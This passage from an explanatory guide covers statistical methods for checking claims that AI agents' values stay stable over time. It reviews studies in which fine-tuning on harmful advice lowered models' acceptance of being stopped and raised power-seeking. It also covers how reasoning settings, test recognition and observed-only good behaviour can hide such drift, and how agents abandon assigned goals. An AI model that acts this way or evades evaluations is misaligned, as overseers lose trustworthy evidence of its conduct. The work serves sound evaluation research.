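months. In the study with 50 agents, drift at month 12 averages −0.6 points and its 90% interval extends to about −2.9, so with a margin of 3 points the claim would have less than a month left. With 400 agents and the same averages, $L$ would be 1.4 points and $r$ would be 0.12 points a month, which gives about 13 more months. Because $T$ combines two bounds, confidence in it is only 90%. The developer should also treat $T$ as the latest date for a new test, because the formula can't anticipate a sudden jump.

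A developer can get earlier warning by running a group of test agents that started before the customers' agents. If the test agents have 18 months of realistic history and no customer's agent has more than 12, a change that typically appears after 15 months will show up in the test group first. The warning may not come if the test agents' histories don't resemble the customers' agents' histories.

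Some events should end a claim before its expiry date. They don't show that the agent has drifted, but they remove the reason for applying the old result. The developer should list them when publishing the claim:

| Event | Effect on the claim | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| The underlying model changes, with or without an announcement | The result describes a different model | Compare the new version with the original |
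| The agent stores or summarizes memories differently | Past use may affect conduct in a new way | Test agents that have built up histories under the new system |
| The agent gains tools or permissions | It can cause harm that the test didn't cover | Add tasks that use them and run both versions |
| The agent serves different users or takes on different work | The tested histories may no longer be typical | Sample new histories and repeat the study |
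| Usage grows, or staff check fewer decisions | The tolerable drift becomes smaller | Compare the existing interval with the narrower margin |
| A different model grades the answers | Old and new scores may not be comparable | Regrade saved answers from both versions |

A company that changes its agent's instructions every week can't run a study with hundreds of agents after each change. It can instead test the current version against the original every quarter and state that the claim applies to the version tested on that date. Between tests, a short set of questions can catch large losses, but passing it isn't enough to extend the claim to a newer version.

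## How a changed agent can pass an equivalence test

An agent that has drifted by exactly the margin should pass an equivalence test only 5% of the time. That rate accounts only for chance and assumes that the test measures the drift users will encounter. A flawed test can miss most of that drift and still give a narrow interval around zero. The clearest example comes from the October 2026 study in which Kaplan trained models on harmful medical advice. Its main result concerns a model that seemed unchanged.

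### The same model with reasoning on and off

Kaplan tested the open models Qwen3.5-9B, which can write out its reasoning before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has no reasoning phase. Kaplan fine-tuned copies of each on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from 0% to 100%. The reference condition was the copy trained only on correct answers, to separate the effect of the harmful content from that of further training.

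The main test measured self-interest by whether a model declines resources, access or autonomy beyond what its task needs. It had 30 question stems with six paraphrases each, or 180 questions. A second test of the same size measured whether a model accepts being stopped or modified, and a third contained 35 harmful requests. Another language model classified every answer. Kaplan calculated intervals by resampling whole stems, because answers to paraphrases of the same stem are correlated.

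Every version answered every question twice at the same settings, so any difference between its two sets of answers was noise. Across 40 combinations of model and settings, the two self-interest scores differed by 0.6 points on average and by about 3 points in a typical case. The 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40, as expected by chance. The smallest drift in self-interest that the test could detect 80% of the time ranged from about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on to about 11 points for Llama.

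The table shows Qwen's results. Drift is the change in the self-interest score relative to the reference. The last two columns show how often the model gave harmful answers to medical questions outside its training data.

| Harmful share of training data | Drift, reasoning on | Drift, reasoning off | Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | Harmful medical answers, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
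| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 2% | 42% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 4% | 51% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 7% | 54% |

With reasoning on, the model trained on 75% harmful data has a 90% interval from −2.9 to +0.9, which would fit within an equivalence margin of 5 points, or even 3. The same model scored 30 points below the reference with reasoning off.

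The first figure fairly describes the model with reasoning on, but it is misleading as a description of the model in general, because operators often shorten reasoning or switch it off to save time and money. In a separate experiment with 75% harmful data, even a little reasoning (at most 256 tokens, roughly a long paragraph) reduced the drift from 21 points to 5.

Kaplan found little sign that the model reasoned its way to a bad answer and then concealed it. Misaligned reasoning came before an aligned answer in only 6 of 349 replies. One possible explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers when it doesn't reason first. Another is that reasoning can bring back the effects of the model's original safety training.

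A developer can guard against this by testing both versions at every setting operators can choose and requiring equivalence at each one. If that takes too many runs, the claim should name the settings tested.

Kaplan also ran an experiment that comes closer to an agent with accumulated memories. Instead of training the model, Kaplan placed 100 earlier medical exchanges in the conversation, written as if the model had given the answers itself. When all the answers were harmful, the self-interest score stayed within 2.5 points of its level with correct answers. But Kaplan ran this experiment only with reasoning on, the setting in which the trained model's 30-point drift had not shown up, so it is still unknown whether harmful memories would shift the score with reasoning off.

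### How firm the three-point bound is

Kaplan treated 5 points as "no effect" when planning the experiments but did not fix it as a margin before measuring, so the 2.9-point figure is an exclusion bound. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) had used a similar method, with bounds set in advance, to test whether cheaper ways of running a model make its answers worse.

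The bound of 2.9 points also leaves out variation between training runs and between servers. A second model trained on the same data from a different random starting point had a bound of 4.3 points. Kaplan measured the 75% model and its reference on different servers, and the unmodified model's scores differed by up to about 3 points between servers. Adding 3 points to the bound of 2.9 would take it past 5.

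Discarding unfinished answers may also hide drift. When a model used up its 8,000 tokens without answering, Kaplan discarded the attempt and asked again, up to three times. In another experiment, Kaplan cut the reasoning off at 4,096 tokens and made the model answer, and the 75% model showed a detectable drift of 4.4 points. More of the drift may occur in the longest deliberations, though Kaplan calls the evidence for this exploratory.

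Discarding failed runs can hide drift in any study. In the experiment with harmful examples in the conversation, the model left 55 of 790 questions unanswered, compared with none after correct examples. If every missing answer had been non-aligned, the overall score would have been almost 7 points lower. A developer should decide beforehand how to count unfinished runs, and check whether the claim still holds if every missing answer from the used agent counts against it.

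The study used chat questions to measure three of the eight dispositions Kaplan had planned to test, in two small models. Most doses had only one training run each, and all the drift came from deliberate training or prompting, not from ordinary use. The study therefore can't show how often reasoning hides drift in larger models or deployed agents. But one example is enough to show that a narrow interval at one setting does not rule out a large change at another.

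### Scores near the ceiling

Kaplan's reference model gave the aligned answer to 96.6% of the self-interest questions when reasoning was on. A large change in disposition can produce only a small change in score when scores are near the top of the scale.

With reasoning off, training on 75% harmful data raised the share of non-aligned answers from 12.2% to 42.6%, which multiplied the odds of a non-aligned answer by about 5.3. The same increase in odds with reasoning on would have raised the share from 3.4% to about 16%. The drift would have been about 12 points instead of 30 just because the model started closer to the ceiling of 100% aligned answers. The observed drift was only 1.2 points, so the ceiling accounts for part of the difference and reasoning for the rest. Kaplan also concludes that the ceiling can't explain the whole difference.

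A ceiling also narrows the interval. When nearly every answer is aligned, answers vary little, so the standard error is small. This is why Kaplan's test could detect a drift as small as 3 points with reasoning on, but no smaller than about 8 points in a similar comparison with reasoning off. The test therefore looked most precise with reasoning on, where it was least able to reveal the change.

Kaplan used a finer scale, with a second language model grading each answer from 1 to 7, but the problem remained because 97% of the reference's answers received a 7. The developer needs harder questions, on which a changed agent could score either higher or lower than the reference. For behavior that must stay near 100%, the methods for rare harmful acts are more suitable than an average score.

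### Could the test have found drift?

In drug research, assay sensitivity is a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. FDA guidance on control groups explains why it matters so much in trials meant to show similarity. Poor sensitivity makes a trial fail if the aim is to show that a new drug is better, but it can make a trial succeed if the aim is to show that the drug is no worse. Unlike a trial that finds a difference, a successful non-inferiority trial generally contains no proof that it could have detected one.

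*Through the looking glass* (Schumi and Wittes, 2011) gives the extreme example of a trial in which an assignment mistake puts half the patients in each group on the new drug and half on the old one. The groups are bound to have similar results, so the trial will probably show non-inferiority even if the new drug is much worse. Similarly, if a programming error loaded the same memory file into the used agent and its reference, the used agent would probably pass an equivalence test even if its values had changed.

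Less obvious flaws can also keep a trial from detecting a real difference. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* (Mo, Lim and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial that compares heart-rhythm drugs in intensive care by counting all deaths within 30 days. Many patients die of other causes, such as sepsis, which obscures any difference between the drugs. In regions where malaria is common, adults often recover without effective treatment, so even a poor drug can have excellent results. A value test has the same weakness if its score depends mostly on whether the agent completed the task, or if its questions are so easy that a badly changed agent would still answer them well.

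European regulators suggest adding a placebo group where possible, though ethics often rule it out. AI developers don't face that obstacle, so they can build a positive control, a version of the agent known to have drifted, and run it through the same test at the same time. The positive control should fail. If it passes, the test has failed to detect known drift, and the used agent's pass is not evidence that its values stayed stable.

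Kaplan's study included a positive control, the Qwen model trained entirely on harmful answers. With reasoning on, it scored 12 points below the reference, so the test detected the change. But the model trained on 75% harmful answers looked unchanged at that setting. A positive control shows only that the test can detect a change of that size and kind. To rule out a 5-point loss, a developer needs a control that has drifted slightly more than that, as judged by a separate measure such as its conduct on realistic tasks. If the claim is about memory, the developer should create the control by planting memories, because fine-tuning may change the agent in a different way.

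Comparing the reference with itself doesn't replace a positive control, because a broken scorer that labeled every answer as aligned would give a difference of zero every time.

### Noise widens the interval, but dilution moves it

Errors that make the two conditions more alike make an equivalence test easier to pass, while random noise makes it harder. Schumi and Wittes's remark that non-inferiority trials "tend to reward the careless" is therefore true of only some kinds of carelessness.

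The difference shows up in the earlier design with 215 agents, a standard deviation of 10 points and a margin of 2 points:

| Flaw in the study | Chance that a stable agent passes | Chance that an agent with a 2-point loss passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 5% |
| Random noise doubles the variance | 33% | 4% |
| A fifth of the drift disappears | 80% | 14% |
| Half of the drift disappears | 80% | 43% |

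Noise mostly hurts the honest developer, whose stable agent now fails the test two times out of three. It doesn't help a changed agent pass, because it widens the interval. But if the measurement misses part of the drift, the interval moves towards zero without widening, and the reader can't tell this from the result.

In drug trials, this dilution often happens when patients switch treatments. If a share $c$ of each group receives the other group's treatment and researchers still compare the original groups, then

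$$\text{observed difference} = (1 - 2c) \times \text{true difference}.$$

*Statistical considerations in the design and analysis of non-inferiority trials* describes simulations by Mo and colleagues in which the true difference equalled the margin of 10 percentage points. In these simulations, a 10% crossover could raise the chance of falsely claiming non-inferiority from 2.5% to 8–10%.

A short calculation gives nearly the same result. With 10% crossover, a true difference of 10 points appears as 8. If the trial has 80% power, its 10-point margin is about 2.8 standard errors, so the missing 2 points equal 0.56 standard errors. The trial now passes falsely when chance moves the result by 1.40 standard errors instead of 1.96, which happens 8% of the time. With 90% power, the false pass rate is 9.5%. More data makes the problem worse, because a very large trial would measure the diluted difference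 of 8 points precisely and almost always find it within the margin.

Agents can cross over too, for example when some used agents start the test without loading their memories or a provider routes some requests to a different model. If the memory fails to load in 20% of the used agents, a true loss of 6 points appears as 4.8 and fits within a margin of 5. Including agents that customers hardly used has a similar effect. If 40% of the agents in a six-week study sat idle and lost nothing, a loss of 8 points among the others would also average 4.8.

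The developer can check the logs for what each agent loaded and how much work it did. But removing the agents that didn't follow the plan is risky. Mo and colleagues discuss a trial that compared reducing the dose of arthritis drugs with continuing the full dose. In the reduced-dose group, 37% of patients took the full dose because their disease was poorly controlled. Excluding these patients may have made dose reduction look safer, because those who remained probably had milder disease. Including them made the difference between the groups smaller. Both analyses supported non-inferiority, but both were probably biased towards it.

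Customers abandon agents that mislead them. If the developer tests only those still in use after six weeks, the agents that changed most may be missing from the sample. The developer should enroll agents on the day of deployment and save their state regularly, so that it can still test abandoned agents.

Some deviations make passing harder. If patients in the new drug's group stop treatment altogether, the new drug tends to look worse than it is. Similarly, an agent's drift would look larger than it is if software failures affected only the used versions and were counted as non-aligned answers.

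### When scoring errors dilute drift

Purely random scoring errors on a continuous scale make the average difference less precise but don't bias it, as *Measurement error in continuous endpoints in randomised trials* and *Effects of differential measurement error in self-reported diet* both explain. But when the score is yes-or-no, equal error rates in both groups pull the difference towards zero, according to *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes*.

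If a scorer recognizes 90% of non-aligned answers and wrongly flags 10% of aligned ones, it multiplies any true difference by $0.90 - 0.10 = 0.80$. In Kaplan's study, the classifier recognized 77% of known harmful medical answers and mislabeled none of the correct ones. For the 75% model with reasoning off, it flagged 42% of answers as harmful, which would correspond to a true rate of about 55%.

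Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel if the same judge scores both versions in the same way. That is true of a judge who adds half a point to every score, but a judge who misses a quarter of the harmful answers from both versions also misses a quarter of the difference between them. The remaining difference may still be large enough to detect, but a developer who wants to rule out drift has to widen the bound on the difference to account for the missed answers, as with a bound on rare violations.

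Ratios are especially vulnerable to false positives. Grint, White and colleagues (2026), in *Imprecision in tuberculosis infection outcomes*, simulated trials in which a new vaccine passed if the data ruled out an increase in infections of 25% or more over the old vaccine. The true increase was exactly 25%. With a perfect blood test, about 2.5% of the trials passed. With a test that detected 95% of infections but also flagged 5% of uninfected children, 97% of the trials passed if the infection risk with the old vaccine was 2%, and 28% passed if it was 8%.

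With a 2% risk, most of the positive results were false, and these false positives were about equally common in both groups. The true increase from 2% to 2.5% therefore appeared as an increase from 6.8% to 7.3%. The absolute difference hardly changed, but the ratio fell from 1.25 to about 1.07. A developer who claims that a rare harmful act became at most 25% more frequent should have people confirm the flagged cases or set the margin as an absolute difference.

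### Changes that cancel in the average

Suppose a developer follows 100 agents, and half gain 10 points in honesty while half lose 10. Random error adds a standard deviation of 8 points to each measured change. The average change is zero, and the measured changes have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10^2 + 8^2} = 12.8$ points. The 90% interval for the average change is −2.1 to +2.1, so the study passes with a margin of 5 points even though every agent changed by twice that amount.

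The spread of the scores shows variation in drift that the average does not. If the developer runs the reference against itself, its scores differ with a standard deviation of 8 points. The used agents vary more, with a standard deviation of 12.8 points, and subtracting the variances gives $\sqrt{12.8^2 - 8^2} = 10$ points of real variation in drift. The developer should report that figure next to the average and, if the claim covers individual agents, also test how many drifted beyond the margin.

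Changes in different values can also cancel out in an overall score. Before the main experiments, Kaplan ran a smaller test covering seven dispositions. In the model trained entirely on harmful advice, the overall score fell by only 2.6 points, with a 95% interval from −8.2 to +2.4. The scores for self-interest and acceptance of oversight fell by about 18 and 16 points. If all seven dispositions counted equally, those two losses alone would have lowered the average by almost 5 points, so the other five scores must have risen by about 3 points on average. The test had only about 25 questions per disposition, so chance could explain such small gains.

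That preliminary study was too small to pass with a margin of 5 points. A larger study with the same average, −2.6, would have passed because its interval would have been narrower.

### One wording standing for many

Drift can also depend on how a question is phrased. Suppose an agent's score has fallen by 6 points on average across all reasonable wordings, but the loss varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 4 points. A developer who uses one wording has about a 40% chance of choosing one where the loss is smaller than 5 points. Running more agents or repeating the question would only measure that smaller loss more precisely.

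In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, a study by Rethink Priorities, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of stability. They asked models to choose between a 50% chance of winning 20 tokens and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens, and estimated the sure amount at which each model stopped choosing the gamble. They repeated each choice 50 times, rephrased the question in 37 ways, and added 31 different sentences that should not have mattered, such as a note that a financial advisor would review the answer.

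GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 hardly changed their answers. For Claude Opus 5, the switching point had a standard deviation of 0.31 tokens across repeated runs. It spanned 0.86 tokens across the most similar 80% of the rephrasings and 0.91 across the most similar 80% of the added sentences. Showing all the sure amounts together instead of separately moved it by 1.46 tokens. Larger numbers mean less stability, so these figures make Claude Opus 5 the least stable of the four, although the paper's text describes it as the most stable.

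The effect of wording may be smaller than it looks from those figures, because a range is usually wider than a standard deviation. If every estimate had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.31 tokens, chance alone would spread the middle 80% over about 0.8 tokens. The 1.46-token shift between the two presentations is harder to explain by chance, so the format of a question seems to matter for this model even if the exact wording doesn't.

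Stable answers aren't always evidence of stable values. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models are steady because they calculate the gamble's expected value, 10 tokens, which is the same however the question is worded. An agent whose values had changed could still do that arithmetic, so these questions would be poor at detecting drift. The models' answers also changed with the stakes. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral when the gamble was worth $10 on average, but at $10 million it would accept about 8% less than the expected value to avoid the risk. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, that discount grew from about 5% to 15%.

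Kaplan's six paraphrases per stem protect against an unlucky choice of words, but all of them are chat questions. A developer should also vary the answer format, the order of the options and the stakes, then calculate drift separately for each variation. If the used agent matches the reference on multiple-choice questions but not in free text, averaging the two results would hide the difference.

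### Agents that recognize the test

If an agent recognizes a question as a test and answers as the reference would, that answer won't show its drift. An agent that recognizes three-quarters of the questions as tests could have a true loss of 12 points but a measured loss of only 3.

Kaplan's questions were easy to recognize as test questions: two language models rated them 6 out of 7 on average for how likely they were to come from a test. Across the 30 self-interest stems, however, answers to those that looked more like tests did not drift any less. The models under study mentioned being tested in their reasoning on 11% to 15% of questions in most conditions. They did so on 75% when the conversation contained 100 harmful examples, and that condition produced no measurable drift. Kaplan takes this as some reassurance that recognition did not shape the results, but the same result would be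 expected if recognition had suppressed the drift. The study had no questions from real users, which could have shown whether it did.

Other evidence on whether recognizing a test changes a model's behavior is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Schoen and colleagues, who added or removed reasoning about being tested and found that this changed how often models acted covertly. Knecht and colleagues made similar changes to open-weight reasoning models and found small effects at most. *A Model Organism* also cites evidence that models may behave more safely because of what they learned about evaluations in training, even when they never mention being tested. Searching the agent's reasoning for such mentions is therefore not enough to rule out this effect.

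*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes an outside evaluator who declined to judge a leading model's alignment. The model had so often mentioned being tested that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

An agent that behaves well only when observed can pass the test even if a positive control fails it. A version trained on harmful advice, for example, may fail because it doesn't try to hide what it learned. The developer can make the agent less likely to recognize the test by building it from real requests, with realistic tools and records. The developer can also compare the agent's behavior on the test with its logged behavior on similar work.

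A developer with access to a model's internal activations can look for changes that don't appear in its answers. In Kaplan's 75% model, an internal measure of power-seeking had moved 71% of the way towards its value in the model trained entirely on harmful data, although the answers with reasoning on looked unchanged. But training on correct advice alone had moved the same measure about twice as far as adding harmful content then did, without making the model's answers less aligned. A shift in such a measure is a good reason to test further, but it can't show whether the agent's conduct has stayed within the margin.

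## Checking published reports of stable values

Most people who rely on a stability claim did not run the study behind it. They have a paper or an announcement in which someone writes that an agent's values "remained stable". To judge that statement, a reader needs six pieces of information:

1. The exact claim: which value, measured how, against which reference condition and over what period. "Stable" can refer to an agent's wording, its choices or its obedience to an instruction.
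2. The margin, the reason for it, and whether the researchers fixed it before they saw the data.
3. The independent unit and how many there were. Thousands of answers may come from ten runs.
4. The 90% interval for drift.
5. The settings tested, such as the prompt, the reasoning mode and the length of the history.
6. The positive control, or any other evidence that the test would have noticed a change.

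If there is no margin, the reader can calculate an exclusion bound and compare it with the largest drift they would tolerate. Papers rarely print this bound, but they often print enough to work it out:

| What the paper reports | Exclusion bound |
|---|---|
| Average change and its standard error (SE) | Size of the change + 1.645 × SE |
| Average change and its 95% interval | Size of the change + 0.42 × the width of the interval |
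| Average change and a two-sided p-value | Size of the change × (1 + 1.645/z), where z is 1.28 for p = 0.20 |
| Only "not significant", with the standard deviation (SD) and number of agents | Up to 3.6 × SD/√n |
| No events in n independent trials | 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n |

For the invented study of 20 agents, the third row gives 6.9 points, as before. If its developer had published only "no significant drift", the fourth row would allow a loss of more than 8 points. Small studies need a larger value than 1.645: 1.83 for 10 runs, 2.13 for 5 and 2.92 for 3. On charts, the shaded band around a line often shows one standard error on each side, and with 10 runs that band contains the true value only about two-thirds of the time.

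### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let six language models repeatedly rewrite their own system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. Each run started from an empty prompt. The model drafted a new version, tried it out in conversations with itself, and either adopted it or declared itself finished. Its task was to improve itself, make itself happier, or do whatever it liked. Each model did three runs of each task, for a total of 54.

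No model developed a value oriented toward deception, manipulation, power-seeking or harm. Each run is an independent unit, so 0 of 54 runs gives an upper bound of 5.4% on the average rate of developing such a value across these models and tasks. The upper bound is 28% for one model (0 of 9 runs) and 63% for one model on one task (0 of 3 runs).

These bounds also assume that the checks would have caught a harmful value. A language-model classifier split the first and last prompt of each run into single statements and named the value in each. This covered 102 prompts, because six runs stopped after one version. A keyword search covered all 134 prompts from the runs without an assigned goal. Together, the two checks covered 203 of the 690 prompts the models wrote. If a model told to improve itself had adopted a manipulative value in its fifth version and dropped it by its twentieth, neither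 check would have found it. An easy positive control would be to plant a deceptive value in a few prompts and see whether the classifier names it, but the methods section describes no such control.

Stroganov also reports that a core of honesty, clarity and curiosity remained stable through more than 100 modifications. The definition of the core is loose: a value belongs to it if it appears in at least five of every model's nine runs. The figure of 100 comes from a single run of GPT-4o, which Stroganov extended to 101 versions. One run can't show how much results vary between runs, so we can't calculate a confidence interval.

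The results of a separate keyword count are less clear. In 22 of the 54 runs (41%, with a 90% interval from about 30% to 52%), the prompt lost at least one of four groups of value words (honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty) that an earlier version had contained. A prompt can lose these words without abandoning the value. One Claude Sonnet 4.5 run ended with the prompt "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together.", which no longer mentions helpfulness but doesn't reject it either.

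Stroganov warns that stable vocabulary does not guarantee aligned behavior, which would take external tests to establish. The study's closest approach to such a test is a blind comparison of answers given under successive prompts. GPT-4o judged its own answers, and a verdict counted only if it chose the same answer in both presentation orders. Its choice changed with the order in all 20 comparisons. Stroganov takes this to mean that rewriting the prompt left the answers unchanged.

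A judge that always prefers whichever answer comes first would also change its choice 20 times out of 20 when the answers are swapped. To distinguish this bias from a real lack of difference between the answers, the judge would need to see some pairs in which one answer is plainly worse. The study also compares each prompt only with its immediate predecessor, so it could miss small changes that add up over 100 versions. Stroganov lists the lack of a comparison between early and late prompts on a standard benchmark as a limitation.

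### Personas in a simulated society

In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) gave language models 1,238 personas based on respondents to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. Each persona had a position on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression. Each held about six conversations on subjects such as retirement age and automation, and carried a summary of each conversation into the next. Another model, Gemini-3-Flash, judged which values the personas expressed.

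Very few personas drifted. The drift rate for GPT-4o was 1.9% under the strict measure, which does not count a "balanced" position as a match for an assigned pole. The intervals below are calculated as if the personas were independent, and the last column as if all the drift came from personas that expressed their assigned values at the start.

| Model | Personas that drifted | 90% interval | Faithful at the start | Drift among faithful personas |
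|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.9% | 1.4% to 2.7% | 44.2% | 4.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 3.9% | 3.1% to 4.9% | 44.6% | 8.7% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 6.4% | 5.3% to 7.6% | 32.1% | 19.9% |

The paper states no margin. A reader who could accept drift in 5% of personas might pass the first two models and fail the third, but the choice of reference condition is a reason for caution. Atif and colleagues measure drift from the first two conversations, and by then more than half of the personas had already failed to express their assigned values. The last column matters because a persona can hardly lose a value it never expressed, although the paper doesn't report how many of the drifting personas had been faithful at the start.

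The change is large when measured from the assigned profiles. The share of personas with traditional, survival-oriented values rose from 10.3% to 18.4% with GPT-4o, and to 37.2% and 39.2% with the other two models. The share with balanced positions on both scales fell from 19.8% to between 6.6% and 13.0%. Both sets of figures can be correct, because the personas changed little after their second conversation but the society's overall mix of values still differed from the one assigned.

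The measure of drift also understates later changes, because it compares the first two conversations with the complete history, which includes those two. If a persona has six conversations and the judge weighs them equally, a shift that begins in the third will appear two-thirds as large as it is. Comparing the first two conversations with the last two would avoid this.

The judge is another weak point. Its agreement with two human annotators on 40 conversations was 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Random errors should have made many stable personas appear to drift, so the low drift rates suggest that the judge tends to make the same error about a persona each time, which could hide real drift. Atif and colleagues describe their percentages as approximate and base their conclusions on the contrast between early failure and later stability.

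The number of independent units may be much smaller than 1,238, because the personas talked to one another and the paper reports one simulated society per model. If each group counts as one replicate, as Zheng and colleagues recommend, each percentage has a sample size of one.

Atif and colleagues also repeated the simulation with 82 personas stripped of demographic details such as age and religion. GPT-4o's drift rate rose from 1.9% to 3.7%, which they call a slight increase. But 3.7% of 82 is three personas, and if the true rate had stayed at 1.9%, three or more would still have drifted about one time in five.

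### Agents that hold to an assigned goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether agents keep pursuing a goal under pressure by putting them in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt set a goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio, and the agent then received news articles and emails urging it to pursue the opposite goal. In another version, the agent first had to pursue a temporary goal, such as profit, and later return to the original.

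Each setting had 20 runs, and the messages varied with the random seed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best. In 240 runs with a temporary goal, its investments never showed drift after it should have switched back. These runs give an upper bound of 1.2% on the average rate of such drift across the settings. For any single setting, where 0 of 20 runs showed drift, the upper bound is 14%.

All 240 clean runs used a forceful prompt that told the agent to ignore everything except its goal. When the prompt merely stated that the goal was profit, and the messages pressed for lower emissions, the same model's drift score exceeded 0.9 out of a maximum of 1. A reader who knew only about the clean runs would badly misjudge an agent with an ordinary prompt.

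The score supports only a one-sided claim. It compares an agent's investments with those in a run without pressure, and sets any change in the opposite direction from drift to zero before averaging. This can exaggerate drift, because random changes in opposite directions no longer cancel out. If an unchanged agent's results varied around zero with a standard deviation of 10 points, its average score would be about 4 points. This makes Claude 3.5 Sonnet's clean record more impressive.

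*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the fund experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It reports that every model except the older GPT-4o-mini showed zero drift over 30 trading periods, apart from minor fluctuations. Each model had 10 runs, so even if we count all 10 as free of drift, the true drift rate could be as high as 26%. In a second environment, where agents ordered the queue in an emergency room, each model had 5 runs, so the rate could be as high as 45% even if no run drifted.

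GPT-4o-mini serves as a positive control only for large drift. Arike and colleagues advised against using their test to compare future models, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet already scored so close to zero.

In the more informative experiment, Menon and colleagues took a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted away from profit and had each newer model continue it for 10 periods. Qwen3-235B and Gemini-2.5-Flash without reasoning, which had shown no drift on their own, generally drifted further. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash with reasoning usually seemed to recognize the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept to the right goal. In a harder version, where the inherited history included 32 periods spent on a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 reliably recovered.

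These results show that the score can detect drift in the newer models, which makes the earlier findings of no drift in those models more credible for the conditions tested. They also show how narrow those conditions were. When an agent takes over another agent's notes or unfinished work, its situation is more like the second experiment than the first.

The inheritance result also has a sample-size problem, because all the continuations in the main experiment started from the same GPT-4o-mini run. The 10 runs per model show how outcomes vary after that one history, and another history might have been easier or harder to resist. Most models recovered much better in the emergency room, where only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift after the corresponding test. Menon and colleagues conclude that the effect of inherited context depends heavily on the environment.

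Some of the measured drift may also have been confusion over an unclear instruction rather than a change in values. Several models invested new money correctly but did not sell the stocks they had inherited. When the prompt stated that the whole budget included existing holdings, GPT-5-mini went from imperfect to consistent adherence, while the other models changed little.

Finally, a reader should check what these studies count as stable. In the emergency room scenario, the assigned goal was to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, and an agent that moved the sickest patients forward scored as drifting. A drift score of zero is evidence that the agent followed its assigned goal, which a developer may want, but it is poor evidence that the agent still cares about patients. Keeping the same goal can also be a fault. When Menon and colleagues rewrote the system prompt halfway through,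 Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently failed to adopt the new goal.

### An equivalence test with a stated margin

Formal equivalence tests also need checking, because the result can depend on the margin. *Response drift across frontier large language models* compared eight models on 62 questions and found all 28 pairs equivalent with a margin of 5 points. With a margin of 3 points, 24 pairs passed.

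The first thing to check is how a study defines "drift." In this study, it is the distance between a model's answer and an expert's reference answer, as rated by 47 people. The study compares different models during the same period, so it provides no evidence that any of them stayed the same over time. Someone who searched for "drift" and "equivalence" could easily cite it as evidence of stability by mistake.

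The numbers for the comparison it does make hold up. The largest gap was between Llama at 77.6% and Qwen at 80.5%, or 2.9 points. Llama's scores varied between questions with a standard deviation of 8 points, and scores for pairs of these models had a correlation of about 0.9. If Qwen's scores varied as much, the standard deviation of the differences is

$$8 \times \sqrt{2 \times (1 - 0.9)} = 3.6 \text{ points}.$$

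Dividing by $\sqrt{62}$ gives a standard error of 0.45, so the exclusion bound is $2.9 + 1.67 \times 0.45 = 3.7$ points. The paper's confidence interval for Llama is inconsistent with a standard deviation of 8. It implies one nearer 14, which would raise the bound to about 4.2. With either bound, the pair passes at a margin of 5 points and fails at 3, as the paper reports.

The result does not hold for every subject. Only 10 questions concerned safety and ethics, and on those Llama scored 71.8% and DeepSeek 76.1%. With the same standard deviation of 3.6 points for the differences, the bound for that pair is 6.4 points, which is outside the margin, so a customer who cared mainly about safety could not rely on the overall result.

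The scale also left little room for differences to show. The eight models averaged 1.8 to 1.9 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 1 meant completely unfaithful to the reference. Ratings clustered near the bottom of a scale hide differences, just as ratings clustered near the top do, and the paper acknowledges that its five-point scale may compress extreme variation.

### A statement that readers can check

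Much of this reconstruction would be unnecessary if developers published a few lines with every stability claim. For the customer-service agent, with invented results, they might read:

1. Claim: after six weeks of use, the agent's choices in dilemmas about product faults were as honest as those of copies restored from the day of deployment and tested in the same week.
2. Margin: 2 points in either direction, based on at most 200 extra harmful decisions a month and fixed before testing began.
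3. Sample: 280 agents, each with its own user, enrolled on the day of deployment. Each answered the same 100 questions, and the claim covers only those questions.
4. Result: a change of −0.4 points, with a 90% interval from −1.4 to +0.6. This is the wider of the intervals with reasoning on and off.
5. Control: copies with planted memories, which had lost slightly more than 2 points of honesty on realistic tasks, failed the same test.

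The third line should also state how many agents dropped out or left questions unanswered, and how the developer counted those cases. A developer who had not fixed a margin would write "none" in the second line and give the exclusion bound, 1.4 points, in the fourth. For a claim about rare harmful acts, the fourth line would give the number of acts, the number of independent trials and the upper bound on the rate.

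A reader can use these lines to reach a different verdict from the developer's without asking for the data. For example, a hospital that could tolerate a loss of only 1 point would see from the fourth line that the study does not rule out a loss of 1.4 points.
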